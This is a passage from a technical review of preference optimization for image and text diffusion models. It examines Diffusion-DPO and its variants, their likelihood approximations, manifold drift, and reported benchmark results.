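Averaged over five scorers, the new method beat plain Diffusion-DPO in 68% of direct comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 55% on SDXL. Adding it to DSPO, which already gives the winner more weight as training proceeds, made little difference on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (a 52% win rate).

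The collapse of FLUX.1-dev is the most dramatic result, but it happened at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a thousand times the one used for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Reducing the rate a hundredfold prevented the collapse but left the model almost unchanged. The paper doesn't report any rates in between, where plain Diffusion-DPO might have worked. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also tested a flow matching version of Diffusion-DPO, training on pairs sampled from the current model. The resulting model was about as good as the original or slightly worse.

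On Stable Diffusion 1.5, much of the gain may come from giving the losers less weight. Holding $\lambda$ constant throughout training gave about two thirds of the improvement. Fine-tuning on winners alone did about as well as the full method, with a PickScore of 0.2168 and an ImageReward of 0.66. As in the DMPO paper's tests, this did not hold on SDXL, where PickScore fell to 0.2228, below the untuned model's, so the losers carry useful information there.

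### Samples that leave the data manifold

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, study what happens to the generated samples rather than the denoising errors. Realistic images occupy a thin region, or manifold, of the space of all possible pixel values. Manifold drift occurs when preference training moves a model's outputs off the region the pretrained model covered.

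The formal definition of drift compares the sets of points that the two models can generate. Taken literally, it could never detect drift in an ordinary flow model, because a smooth velocity field maps Gaussian noise onto the whole space. In their experiments, Han and colleagues trained a small flow matching model on a curved surface in three dimensions with two bumps and a dip, then fine-tuned it on pairs in which a point on a bump always beat a point in the dip. They used a tolerance instead of the formal definition, counting a sample as on the surface if its height was within 0.15 of the correct value.

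FlowDPO, in the table below, is Diffusion-DPO with velocity errors in place of noise errors:

| Method | Samples in the preferred region | Samples on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, beta 1 | 92% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, beta 10 | 77% | 3% |
| FlowDPO, beta 100 | 43% | 88% |
| Winners only | 94% | 88% |
| FlowDPO, beta 1, plus a winners-only term | 92% | 89% |
| FlowDPO, beta 1, with Fu and colleagues' scaling | 66% | 22% |

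The preferred region is defined only by horizontal position, so with a beta of 1 the model learned the horizontal position of its samples but not their height. With a beta of 100 it learned almost nothing, since the preferred region already spans 40% of the surface's length.

Han and colleagues think samples leave the surface because the loss subtracts the loser's error. Their theorem does not establish this, because it applies to any loss. If a gradient step starts to move a sample partly at right angles to the surface, a small enough step will take it off the surface. The table is better evidence, since training on winners alone kept most samples on the surface, and so did adding a winners-only term to FlowDPO. Their own method, ThermoDPO, adds a term that prevents the loss from being low while the winner's error is high. The method put 93% of samples in the preferred region and 92% on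 the surface.

They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text legibly, using one pair for each of 1,000 prompts. At the usual guidance strength, FlowDPO raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered GenEval from 0.63 to 0.46. Fine-tuning on winners alone raised the text score to 0.74 and GenEval to 0.70. Both scores are automatic. The researchers did not measure distance from the manifold or likelihood, so drift is only one possible explanation of the lower GenEval score.

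Even if the subtraction causes the errors, the likelihood approximation may not be the cause, because exact DPO also subtracts a term for the loser. In the surface experiment, the exact loss would depend only on the likelihoods of points on the bumps and in the dip, so it would not directly constrain the space above and below the surface.

### Language models have the same problem with exact likelihoods

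In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with ordinary DPO on pairs of answers. The average log-likelihoods of both preferred and rejected answers fell on the test set. Computing these log-likelihoods involved no ELBO or denoising error.

Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in the winner's likelihood largely to similarity between the two answers. In one of their examples, both answers are the single word "Female." They also computed the language-model counterpart of $G_w\cdot G_l$ before DPO training and found it positive for 71% of test pairs. When this product is positive, the winner's likelihood can fall, but only if the loser's gradient is also long enough. Their remedy, which resembles Fu and colleagues', is to multiply the loser's log-ratio by a factor below 1. This helps the winner but reduces the margin somewhat. *Differential Information Distribution*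 (2025) describes a variant that projects the gradient so that a small enough step raises the winner's likelihood while still lowering the DPO loss. The success of such safeguards on image models is therefore not evidence that they correct a fault in the likelihood approximation.

Another explanation is that the DPO loss compares only the outputs in the dataset. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the same loss also follows from a different problem, where the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only those outputs. If $u$ is an output's probability divided by its reference probability, its penalty is proportional to $u\log u$, which is lowest at $u = 1/e$. If some output outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, every optimum of this second problem cuts the probability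 of each output in the dataset, winners included, to at most 37% of its reference value. This doesn't prove that training will find such a solution, but nothing in the loss rules it out. The same reasoning applies to images, since any dataset contains a negligible fraction of possible images.

Quality can also deteriorate in language models. Pipano and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the starting model's. The DPO model won 51.8% of the time after one epoch and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% became less likely in each of the next three.

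### Some of the fall is unavoidable

Even a perfect method would lower some of these likelihoods. Suppose the images in the pairs are samples from the reference model. Averaged over winners and losers together, the log-likelihood ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta) \leq 0$$

Any change to the model's image distribution makes this average negative, so the winners and losers cannot both become more likely on average. Similarly, if the reference model is the best possible denoiser of its own images, any change in its predictions raises the average error. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the errors on winners and losers could both fall because the images in Pick-a-Pic come largely from other models, so Stable Diffusion 1.5 could still get better at denoising them.

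The winners alone can also become less likely under the ideal solution. Let rewards be Gaussian with mean zero, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of $r/\beta$ over the reference model's images. The ideal log-likelihood ratio is $r/\beta - \log Z$, with $\log Z = s^2/2$. The better of two random images has an average $r/\beta$ of $0.56\,s$, so even if people always choose the better image, the average for winners is

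$$0.56\,s - \frac{s^2}{2}$$

This is negative once $s$ exceeds 1.13. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the earlier estimate put beta at about 0.03, so rewards with a standard deviation of 1 would give an $s$ of about 33. The ideal model would then concentrate on images far better than the typical winner, making the typical winner less likely. Real training stops long before this point, but a falling winner likelihood is not in itself a sign of failure. Deteriorating images are more worrying, but the summarization experiment shows that deterioration can occur with exact likelihoods too.

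### How to tell the causes apart

A rising denoising error on winners could mean that their likelihood is falling, as it does in language models, or that only the ELBO is falling while the likelihood stays the same. *DEFLECT* (2026), which applies a similar loss to robot control, distinguishes the likelihood from the ELBO for this reason.

The most direct test would be to track log-likelihoods and ELBOs through the same training run. At each checkpoint, one would compute the log-likelihoods of a fixed set of winners and losers from the probability-flow ODE described at the start, and their ELBOs from denoising errors, using the derived timestep weights and many draws of noise. If a winner's likelihood falls by about as much as its ELBO, the errors are tracking the likelihood correctly. If the ELBO falls much further, the gap between the two has widened.

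Solving the ODE at every training step would take too much compute, but it could be solved for an occasional measurement. Measuring 500 pairs at five checkpoints with 100 solver steps would take 500,000 network evaluations, each with a backward pass. Fu and colleagues' training run needed about 16 million evaluations.

Part of any discrepancy in the result could arise because, as the previous section noted, the ODE and the step-by-step sampler may generate different distributions after fine-tuning. Overfitting could also contribute, so held-out pairs should be measured as well as training pairs. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* attributes to overfitting a failure on eight clusters of points, where Diffusion-DPO strayed from the ideal distribution and collapsed when trained for too long.

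No published study seems to have tracked ODE likelihoods alongside denoising errors during Diffusion-DPO training. *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple* (Tee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) plots a "likelihood ratio" for winners that falls as images become blurrier, but the ratio is estimated from the denoising errors themselves, so it cannot separate the two explanations. The sign in the printed formula also appears to be reversed, since as written the ratio would rise with the error. Their run also differed from ordinary Diffusion-DPO by training the model on reversed preferences whenever the prompt was missing. Kawata and colleagues estimated true density ratios for points in a plane, but the losses they report combine winners and losers.

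Even if a complete record of likelihoods showed that the winners' likelihoods fell, training on the exact DPO loss might have lowered them less, because the approximation also affects the direction of each training step. Testing this requires training a model on the exact loss. The three-dimensional surface would be a good place to try it, because Han and colleagues' runs took about five minutes each on an ordinary processor, and in three dimensions the likelihood can be computed from the ODE without random estimates of the divergence. If the samples from a model trained on exact likelihoods also left the surface, the DPO objective would be enough to explain the drift. If they stayed on the surface at the same beta and with a similar share of them preferred, the approximation would be the likely cause.

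## Experiments that replace one approximation at a time

Training a large generator on the exact DPO loss would take too much compute, so several teams have instead changed one step of the derivation and trained a model on the resulting loss. If the model improved and nothing else changed, the original step was making it worse, but most of these studies also changed something else.

### Inversion-DPO and the posterior substitution

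Diffusion-DPO takes its noisy images from the forward process because the model's own posterior over trajectories is impractical to sample. In Inversion-DPO, Li and colleagues recover them by running a sampler backwards. The sampler is DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the image. At each step it uses the predicted noise to guess the clean image $\hat x_0$, then mixes that guess with the same predicted noise at the next lower noise level:

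$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Going the other way requires the prediction at $x_t$, which we don't have yet. DDIM inversion assumes that the prediction barely changes between neighbouring steps and uses the one at $x_{t-1}$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1} + \left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-\bar\alpha_t}\right)\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},\,t-1)$$

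Repeating this from a finished image gives a full path $x_1, \dots, x_T$. If the sampler started from the noise $x_T$, it would roughly regenerate the image.

The next step is to evaluate the trajectory log-ratio along that path. Suppose the trained model did the inverting. Each $x_{t-1}$ then lies at the mean of the trained model's step from $x_t$, so the trained model's log-density there is a constant. The reference model's log-density falls with the squared distance between the two models' means. After converting means to noise predictions and dropping the coefficients, Li and colleagues get

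$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\ \propto\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(S_w - S_l))$, where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the winner's and loser's sums. It has two squared terms instead of Diffusion-DPO's four, and it no longer includes the true noise.

### Is the inverted loss exact?

Li and colleagues incorrectly say that every term can now be computed exactly. DDIM has $\sigma_t = 0$, so its steps are point masses instead of Gaussians, and the log-ratio is infinite or undefined wherever the two models disagree. The derivation keeps $\sigma_t$ positive until it drops the coefficient, which contains $1/\sigma_t^2$.

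A deterministic sampler has a well-defined likelihood, but it comes from the density of the starting noise to which the image inverts and from how much the sampler stretches or compresses space along the path. The loss includes neither quantity. The starting-noise densities cancel only if the trained and reference models use the same path, but each model would invert the same image to a different noise.

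The sign is also in doubt. The printed loss has a plus sign, which is right if the trained model does the inverting. But in the paper's diagram of the method and its discussion of limitations, the pretrained reference model does it. In that case, the path follows the reference model's means, and the log-ratio becomes minus the sum. With a plus sign, training rewards changing the predictions on winners, whereas a minus sign rewards leaving those alone and changing the predictions on losers.

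With either sign, squaring discards the direction of the change. For example, suppose a one-step sampler outputs a single number instead of an image by multiplying its starting noise, a standard Gaussian, by $s$, and the reference model has $s = 1$. If the winner is 0 and the loser is 1, the true margin is $1/(2s^2) - 1/2$, which is 1.5 for a trained model with $s = 0.5$ and −0.28 for one with $s = 1.5$. The reference model inverts the loser to a noise of 1, which the two trained models map to 0.5 and 1.5. Both outputs are 0.5 away from the reference model's, so the loss is the same for both models even though the first is better. If the trained model does the inverting and the sign is plus, the loss ranks them in the wrong order.

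The gradient has the same problem. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every squared difference and its gradient are zero, whereas the DPO loss has a non-zero gradient there. In a model with Gaussian steps, that non-zero gradient comes from how the steps leading to a particular image differ from the model's average steps, and inversion puts every step at the average. The loss as printed therefore could not start training. The code may instead compare the trained model's prediction with the noise recorded during inversion, which differs slightly because it comes from the neighbouring timestep. In that case, inversion error supplies the initial signal.

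### What Inversion-DPO's results support

Whatever the loss computes, it produced good scores on SDXL. Li and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps on Pick-a-Pic v2:

| Model and training | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, untuned | 0.223 | 6.07 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 0.227 | 6.05 |
| SDXL, inverted path, one random timestep | 0.228 | 6.11 |
| SDXL, whole path, 20 inversion steps | 0.228 | 6.08 |
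| SDXL, whole path, 40 inversion steps | 0.229 | 6.13 |
| SDXL, whole path, 80 inversion steps | 0.232 | 6.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 0.212 | 5.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, inverted path, one random timestep | 0.212 | 5.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, whole path | 0.212 | 5.74 |

The rows with one random timestep come closest to isolating the posterior substitution, because Diffusion-DPO also uses one timestep per update. The difference is 0.001 on SDXL and zero on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This comparison also changes the loss from four terms to two, so it doesn't test the source of the noisy images alone. Most of the SDXL gain appears only with the whole path and 80 steps. The extra steps make the inversion more accurate, as Li and colleagues argue, but they also add compute and put an average over many timesteps inside the sigmoid.

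The claim of training more than twice as fast is based on the number of training steps. With 20 inversion steps, the model reached a PickScore of 0.2247 after 1,000 training steps, while Diffusion-DPO needed 2,000 to reach 0.2245. But inverting a pair takes 40 network evaluations at 20 steps and 160 at 80, while a complete Diffusion-DPO update takes four. If the reference model does the inverting, developers could do it once and store the paths. Li and colleagues also retrained Diffusion-DPO themselves, and their version scored below the released checkpoint's 0.227, which they attribute to limited hardware.

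In a user study, ten people preferred Inversion-DPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's 72.7% of the time and to untuned SDXL's 66.5% of the time. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the same people would therefore have preferred untuned SDXL to Diffusion-DPO 57% of the time. PickScore ranks Diffusion-DPO above untuned SDXL, so the Diffusion-DPO images in the study may have been unusually weak.

Two other methods from 2025, DDIM-InPO and SmPO-Diffusion, both by Lu, Wang and colleagues, also use inversion. As Li and colleagues describe them, DDIM-InPO treats the diffusion model as a single-step generator and fine-tunes only the latent variables most closely related to the preference data, while SmPO-Diffusion replaces the hard winner and loser labels with smoothed preferences and estimates noisy images with several DDIM inversion steps followed by a renoising step. Because DDIM-InPO also fine-tunes selectively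 and SmPO-Diffusion also softens the labels, a higher score for either full method wouldn't show that inversion was responsible.

### LLaDA 1.5: more draws inside the sigmoid

The best-controlled evidence on the Jensen step comes from LLaDA 1.5, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model for text. The forward process hides tokens, and the model learns to fill them in. Zhu and colleagues trained it with DPO, using ELBOs in place of log-likelihoods, and kept the average over timesteps inside the sigmoid as far as compute allowed.

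Let $\hat s$ be the estimate of beta times the surrogate margin from a finite number of random draws. Their theorem bounds two errors by the variance of this one quantity, averaged over preference pairs:

$$\text{bias of the loss} \leq \mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\Big], \qquad \text{variance of a pair's loss due to sampling} \leq 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\big]$$

Both bounds hold because the slope of $\log\sigma$ never exceeds 1. The 4 could be lowered to 1, because the variance of a quantity is at most its mean squared distance from any fixed number, including the loss at the true margin. A similar result for the gradient adds a term for the variance of the margin's gradient.

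They reduce the variance in three ways. The simplest is to estimate each ELBO from eight draws instead of one. They also spread the draws over different timesteps. With $n_t$ timesteps and $n_m$ masked versions of the text at each, the variance of an ELBO estimate is

$$\frac{V_{\text{time}}}{n_t} + \frac{V_{\text{mask}}}{n_t\,n_m}$$

where $V_{\text{time}}$ is the variance between timesteps and $V_{\text{mask}}$ is the variance within them. For a fixed total $n_t n_m$, this is smallest with one masked version per timestep. Finally, the trained and reference models share the same draws, as they do in Diffusion-DPO's training loop. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, though statisticians more often call it using common random numbers.

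Standard Diffusion-DPO uses one draw, so only the other two changes would be new to it. Doubling the number of draws halves the variance, and therefore halves the limit on how much the Jensen step can add to the loss.

The ablation varies only the sampling. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, HumanEval tests programming, and Arena-Hard compares answers to difficult user requests:

| Timesteps × masks per timestep | Shared draws | Variance of $\hat s$ | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
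|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

The overall gains over the earlier LLaDA model are 4.7 points on GSM8K, 3.0 on HumanEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. They include the effect of 350,000 new preference pairs, some with answers written by more advanced models. In the one-draw row, which leaves out the better sampling, the gains are 1.5 points on GSM8K, 1.2 on HumanEval and 3.5 on Arena-Hard.

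Going from one draw to eight takes eight times the compute. Comparing 1 × 4 with 4 × 1 is cleaner, since both use four draws. Spreading the draws over four timesteps gave a higher score on all nine benchmarks in the study, which is hard to dismiss even though each difference is small (HumanEval has only 164 problems) and each setting seems to have had a single training run.

Better sampling seems to have helped this model, but it is unclear whether it did so by shrinking the Jensen gap or by making the gradient less noisy. Training one model with eight draws inside one sigmoid and another on the average of eight separate one-draw losses would separate the two explanations. Both methods would take the same compute and reduce the noise, but averaging separate losses would leave the Jensen step in place. The ablation does not include this pair of runs.

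The measured variances also differ more than expected. For a fixed model, using four draws instead of one should cut the variance by a factor of four, but the table shows a factor of 20. If the estimates are accurate, the two models must differ, with the one-draw model's margins varying much more from draw to draw. The Jensen step can add at most one eighth of the variance to the loss, which is 5.5 for the one-draw model. The actual increase was probably far smaller, because sampling gave the loss itself a variance of only 0.087. Most of the variation must have been in pairs with margins so large that the log-sigmoid is nearly flat.

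The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where the model without shared draws did better on GSM8K than the one-draw model and had the best Arena-Hard score of all, even though the variance of $\hat s$ was about a thousand times higher. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate draws expose the model to more varied data.

Another explanation is that the noise kept the sigmoid from down-weighting pairs with large margins. With a standard deviation of 47, a pair with a true margin of 5 has a noisy margin below zero about 46% of the time. Its average factor in the gradient is then about 0.46, instead of 0.007 without noise. Training would hardly slow down as margins grew, much as if the loss were linear. The variance of the gradient also predicts the scores better than the variance of $\hat s$ does. The gradient variance was 10.6 without sharing, 13.0 for one shared draw, and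 2.5 for the 4 × 1 setting with sharing.

The extra draws evidently aren't essential at larger scale. *LLaDA2.0*, which has several of the same authors, estimates each ELBO from a single draw when training models of up to 100 billion parameters on 1.5 million preference pairs.

The closest experiment on image generators is the SDXL one with whole inverted paths, but it changed too many other things to isolate the effect of one approximation. An image version of the LLaDA 1.5 ablation would be simple to run and would need four network evaluations per draw.

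### Linear-DPO: a different factor on the gradient

A loss that is linear in the margin has no Jensen gap at all, since the average of a linear function is the function of the average. Despite its name, Linear-DPO does not use such a loss. Li and colleagues make the factor on the gradient linear. With $M$ for the margin of a single draw, Diffusion-DPO multiplies the gradient by $s\,\sigma(-M)$, where $s$ is the combined scale. Linear-DPO removes the outer $s$ and replaces the sigmoid:

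$$\text{factor} = \mathrm{clip}\big(0.5 - 0.2\,M,\ \eta,\ 1\big)$$

Here clip keeps the value between a small floor $\eta$ and 1, and $\eta = 0.01$ worked best. Between these limits, this is the gradient factor of the loss $0.1\,(M-2.5)^2$, which pulls every draw towards a margin of 2.5. If all draws stay between the limits, the Jensen step adds exactly $0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$ to that loss. For the log-sigmoid it adds at most $0.125\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$, so changing the function by itself makes little difference to the Jensen gap.

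The reasons that Li and colleagues give concern the gradient instead, chiefly their objection that the sigmoid fades too early for a model to refine fine details. At equal margins, though, their own factor fades sooner over much of the range:

| Margin | Sigmoid factor | Linear factor |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
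| 5 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

If Linear-DPO's updates last longer, the lower scale is a likelier reason than the new function. Li and colleagues use a scale of 250 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In the earlier example, a scale of 2,500 gave a margin of 7.5, which almost eliminated the draw's contribution. At 250, the margin is 0.75 and the linear factor is 0.35. For the same two models, the lower scale also makes the variance of the margin a hundred times smaller, which shrinks the Jensen gap far more than the new function does.

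The reference model also moves 0.5% of the way towards the trained model after every update, so it trails by roughly 200 updates and no longer keeps training close to the original model. Moving it 1% or 10% per update gave worse results than keeping it fixed. The learning rate is $5\times10^{-6}$, about 500 times the $10^{-8}$ that Li and colleagues cite for existing methods. Removing the outer $s$ doesn't offset this increase, because a constant multiplier has little effect under their optimizer, AdamW, which rescales gradients.

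The results below are for Pick-a-Pic prompts, except the last row, which uses prompts from another preference dataset, HPDv2. HPSv3 is a more recent predictor of human preferences:

| Model and measure | Untuned | Winners only | Diffusion-DPO | Linear-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.2075 | 0.2137 | 0.2119 | 0.2177 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
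| SDXL, PickScore | 0.2229 | 0.2171 | 0.2271 | 0.2283 |
| SDXL, HPSv3 | 6.66 | 6.01 | 7.16 | 7.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, HPSv3 | 12.18 | 11.99 | 12.84 | 13.62 |

The improvement is large on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and slight on SDXL. For both, Li and colleagues compared their best checkpoint with existing Diffusion-DPO weights, so batch size, learning rate and checkpoint selection may all have contributed. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, they trained both methods themselves. Linear-DPO's image scored higher than Diffusion-DPO's for 64% of 2,532 prompts on HPSv3, 57% on PickScore and 50% on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

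The training data mattered more than the loss. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium trained on Pick-a-Pic, whose images come largely from older models, scored 11.59 with Diffusion-DPO and 11.84 with Linear-DPO, both below the untuned model. Training on filtered pairs from newer generators raised Linear-DPO's score to 13.62. For Diffusion-DPO on those pairs, the paper reports 12.84 in one table and 13.27 in another, apparently for the same test. Linear-DPO's lead on the newer pairs is either 0.78 or 0.35, while switching to those pairs raised each method's score by at least 1.25.

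One ablation isolates the shape of the factor. On a subset of Pick-a-Pic, Li and colleagues compared the linear function with a sigmoid and two asymmetric curves, all rescaled to similar ranges. The linear function gave the highest PickScore, followed by the sigmoid. This suggests that the shape has some effect, but it isn't evidence about the Jensen step because none of these factors corresponds to a linear loss.

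A more decisive experiment would use a constant factor, which corresponds to a linear loss, and keep the scale, reference model and learning rate unchanged. This would remove the Jensen gap, but also the mechanism that stops training on pairs the model already ranks correctly, so any change in results would be hard to attribute to the gap alone.

### DDSPO: a different target at each timestep

Kim and colleagues change what the network should predict. In DDSPO (direct diffusion score preference optimization), the true noise $\epsilon$ gives way to the predictions of two other models, $\epsilon_*^w$ for the winner and $\epsilon_*^l$ for the loser. The loss otherwise has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's:

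$$-\log\sigma\Big(-s\big(\big[\|\epsilon_*^w-\epsilon_\theta^w\|^2 - \|\epsilon_*^w-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}^w\|^2\big] - \big[\|\epsilon_*^l-\epsilon_\theta^l\|^2 - \|\epsilon_*^l-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}^l\|^2\big]\big)\Big)$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta^w$ is the trained model's prediction on the noisy winner, and the other terms are defined similarly. Setting both targets to the true noise gives back Diffusion-DPO.

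Kim and colleagues change only the targets, though they present this as supervision from actual denoising steps instead of the forward process. The noisy images still come from the forward process, and they acknowledge that this is an approximation. In one version of the method, the change to the targets is smaller than it seems.

In that version, the targets come from the two models mentioned earlier, one trained on winners and the other on losers. A perfect denoiser of winners predicts the average noise over all the winners that could have produced a given noisy image. The winner's part of the loss is a difference of two squared errors, so the terms quadratic in the target cancel and the rest is linear in it. Replacing the true noise with its average therefore doesn't change the average of that part. With perfect targets, DDSPO would have the same average margin over the dataset as Diffusion-DPO,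 with less random variation inside the sigmoid. It would then reduce the Jensen gap, which requires training two extra models, but would not correct the posterior substitution.

The other version needs no preference labels. The winner's target is the reference model's prediction for the original prompt, and the loser's target is its prediction for a damaged prompt, such as one with 40% to 70% of the tokens removed. The winner's part of the loss has its minimum at the reference model, so it further penalizes moving away from that model. The loser's part initially pushes the prediction away from the one for the damaged prompt and towards the one for the full prompt. Image generators already extrapolate in a similar direction when they sample with classifier-free guidance, so this version may work partly by building extra guidance into the weights.

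The best-controlled comparison uses this label-free version on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Every method trained on the same image pairs, which the model generated from 200,000 original and damaged prompts. T2I-CompBench, like GenEval, measures how well images follow their prompts:

| Training | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.4245 | 0.3150 | 13.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.4841 | 0.3723 | 18.02 |
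| DSPO | 0.4841 | 0.3793 | 18.28 |
| DSPO with the new targets | 0.4978 | 0.3854 | 17.12 |
| DDSPO | 0.5045 | 0.3823 | 16.39 |

About three quarters of DDSPO's gain on GenEval also appears with Diffusion-DPO, so that part comes from the pairs. The new targets add the remaining 0.02, and they improve DSPO by a similar amount. DDSPO's lead on T2I-CompBench is uncertain because another table in the paper gives it 0.3723, the same score as Diffusion-DPO. Every method trains on the same images, but DDSPO also uses the damaged prompts during training, and the winner's target adds regularization. The smaller rise in FID is consistent with that regularization.

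A test in two dimensions has a similar limitation. Kim and colleagues gave each condition its own cluster of points and fine-tuned on just two preference pairs per condition. Diffusion-DPO and DSPO blurred the clusters together, while DDSPO separated them but shifted their centres slightly. With only two pairs, a loss that targets the noise added to those points can easily overfit. DDSPO's targets come from a model trained on the whole distribution, so they contain information that the two pairs lack.

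With human labels from Pick-a-Pic, DDSPO raised SDXL's PickScore from 0.2227 to 0.2271, compared with 0.2261 for Diffusion-DPO. The label-free version reached 0.2270. Because it was trained without human preferences, a more accurate treatment of those preferences cannot explain its score.

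## Evidence from reinforcement learning that uses the same likelihood estimate

Most of those experiments changed several things at once. In reinforcement learning, researchers have made some cleaner comparisons by testing different likelihood estimates with the same model and reward.

In this setting, the model generates several images for a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The gradient of the average reward is

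$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x_0)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\big[A(x_0)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_0)\big]$$

where the advantage $A(x_0)$ is the image's reward minus the average for its prompt. Images with positive advantages play the part of winners, and images with negative advantages play the part of losers. Once again the formula needs a log-likelihood that a diffusion model doesn't provide.

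### Recorded trajectories or fresh noise

A model that has just generated an image also has the trajectory that led to it. This matters because of an exact identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{0:T})\big]$$

The recorded trajectory is a sample from the model's own posterior, which Diffusion-DPO can't sample from. A gradient computed from that trajectory is therefore correct on average, as long as the model hasn't changed since it generated the image. The alternative method discards the trajectory, adds fresh noise to the finished image and uses an ELBO, which again substitutes the noising process for the posterior. Comparing the two methods is the closest thing to a direct test of that substitution on a large image generator.

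If the ELBO gap is zero, the ELBO gives a less noisy gradient than the trajectory does, without adding any error. This is because its term for a timestep equals the trajectory's term averaged over the random noise that the sampler added in that step.

Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, made this comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They varied the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler separately. The losses were a plain policy gradient, GRPO (which limits how much the likelihood ratio can affect an update) and two "proximal" losses that penalize moving far from the model that generated the images. The samplers either added fresh noise at each step or solved an ODE without adding any. The reward was the GenEval score, so PickScore in this table measures something the models were not trained on. Its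 values here are on a scale 100 times larger than in the earlier tables:

| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Trajectory | Noisy | 0.92 | 21.39 |
| Plain | ELBO | Noisy | 0.90 | 22.00 |
| Plain | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 |
| Proximal gradient | ELBO | Noisy | 0.96 | 23.25 |
| Proximal gradient | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.85 |
| Proximal regression | ELBO | Noisy | 0.94 | 22.79 |
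| Proximal regression | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.97 |
| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 0.94 | 22.45 |

With the ELBO and the ODE sampler, the proximal gradient loss reached 0.95 in 90 GPU hours, averaged over three runs. FlowGRPO, an earlier method that uses trajectories, needed 423 GPU hours. The plain loss with trajectories used about 750 GPU hours and reached only 0.93. Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate matters more than the loss.

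(They describe the gain as going from 0.24 to 0.95. The 0.24 is the untuned model's score without classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that strengthens the prompt's influence. With guidance, which they say they used when evaluating on GenEval, the untuned model scores 0.63.)

The ELBO method was 1.24 times as fast as FlowGRPO with a noisy sampler and 4.68 times as fast with the ODE sampler. The larger speedup came mainly from generating each image in 10 steps instead of 40, but it also depended partly on the ELBO, since trajectory densities are undefined when a sampler adds no noise. But in the top two rows of the table, where only the estimate differs, the trajectory method has the slightly higher GenEval score.

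A large image generator still learned with the posterior substitution, which also made training much faster. This isn't evidence that the ELBO estimated the likelihood accurately. Choi and colleagues attribute their results to the quality of the likelihood estimate, but they never measured the ELBO gap, and only the slower method has a gradient that is correct on average.

The result seems to extend beyond one model and one set of prompts. The tuned model scored 0.93 on kinds of objects and counts it hadn't seen in training, up from 0.64. The same method raised FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.93, although its aesthetic score fell slightly.

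### The standard ELBO was the unstable one

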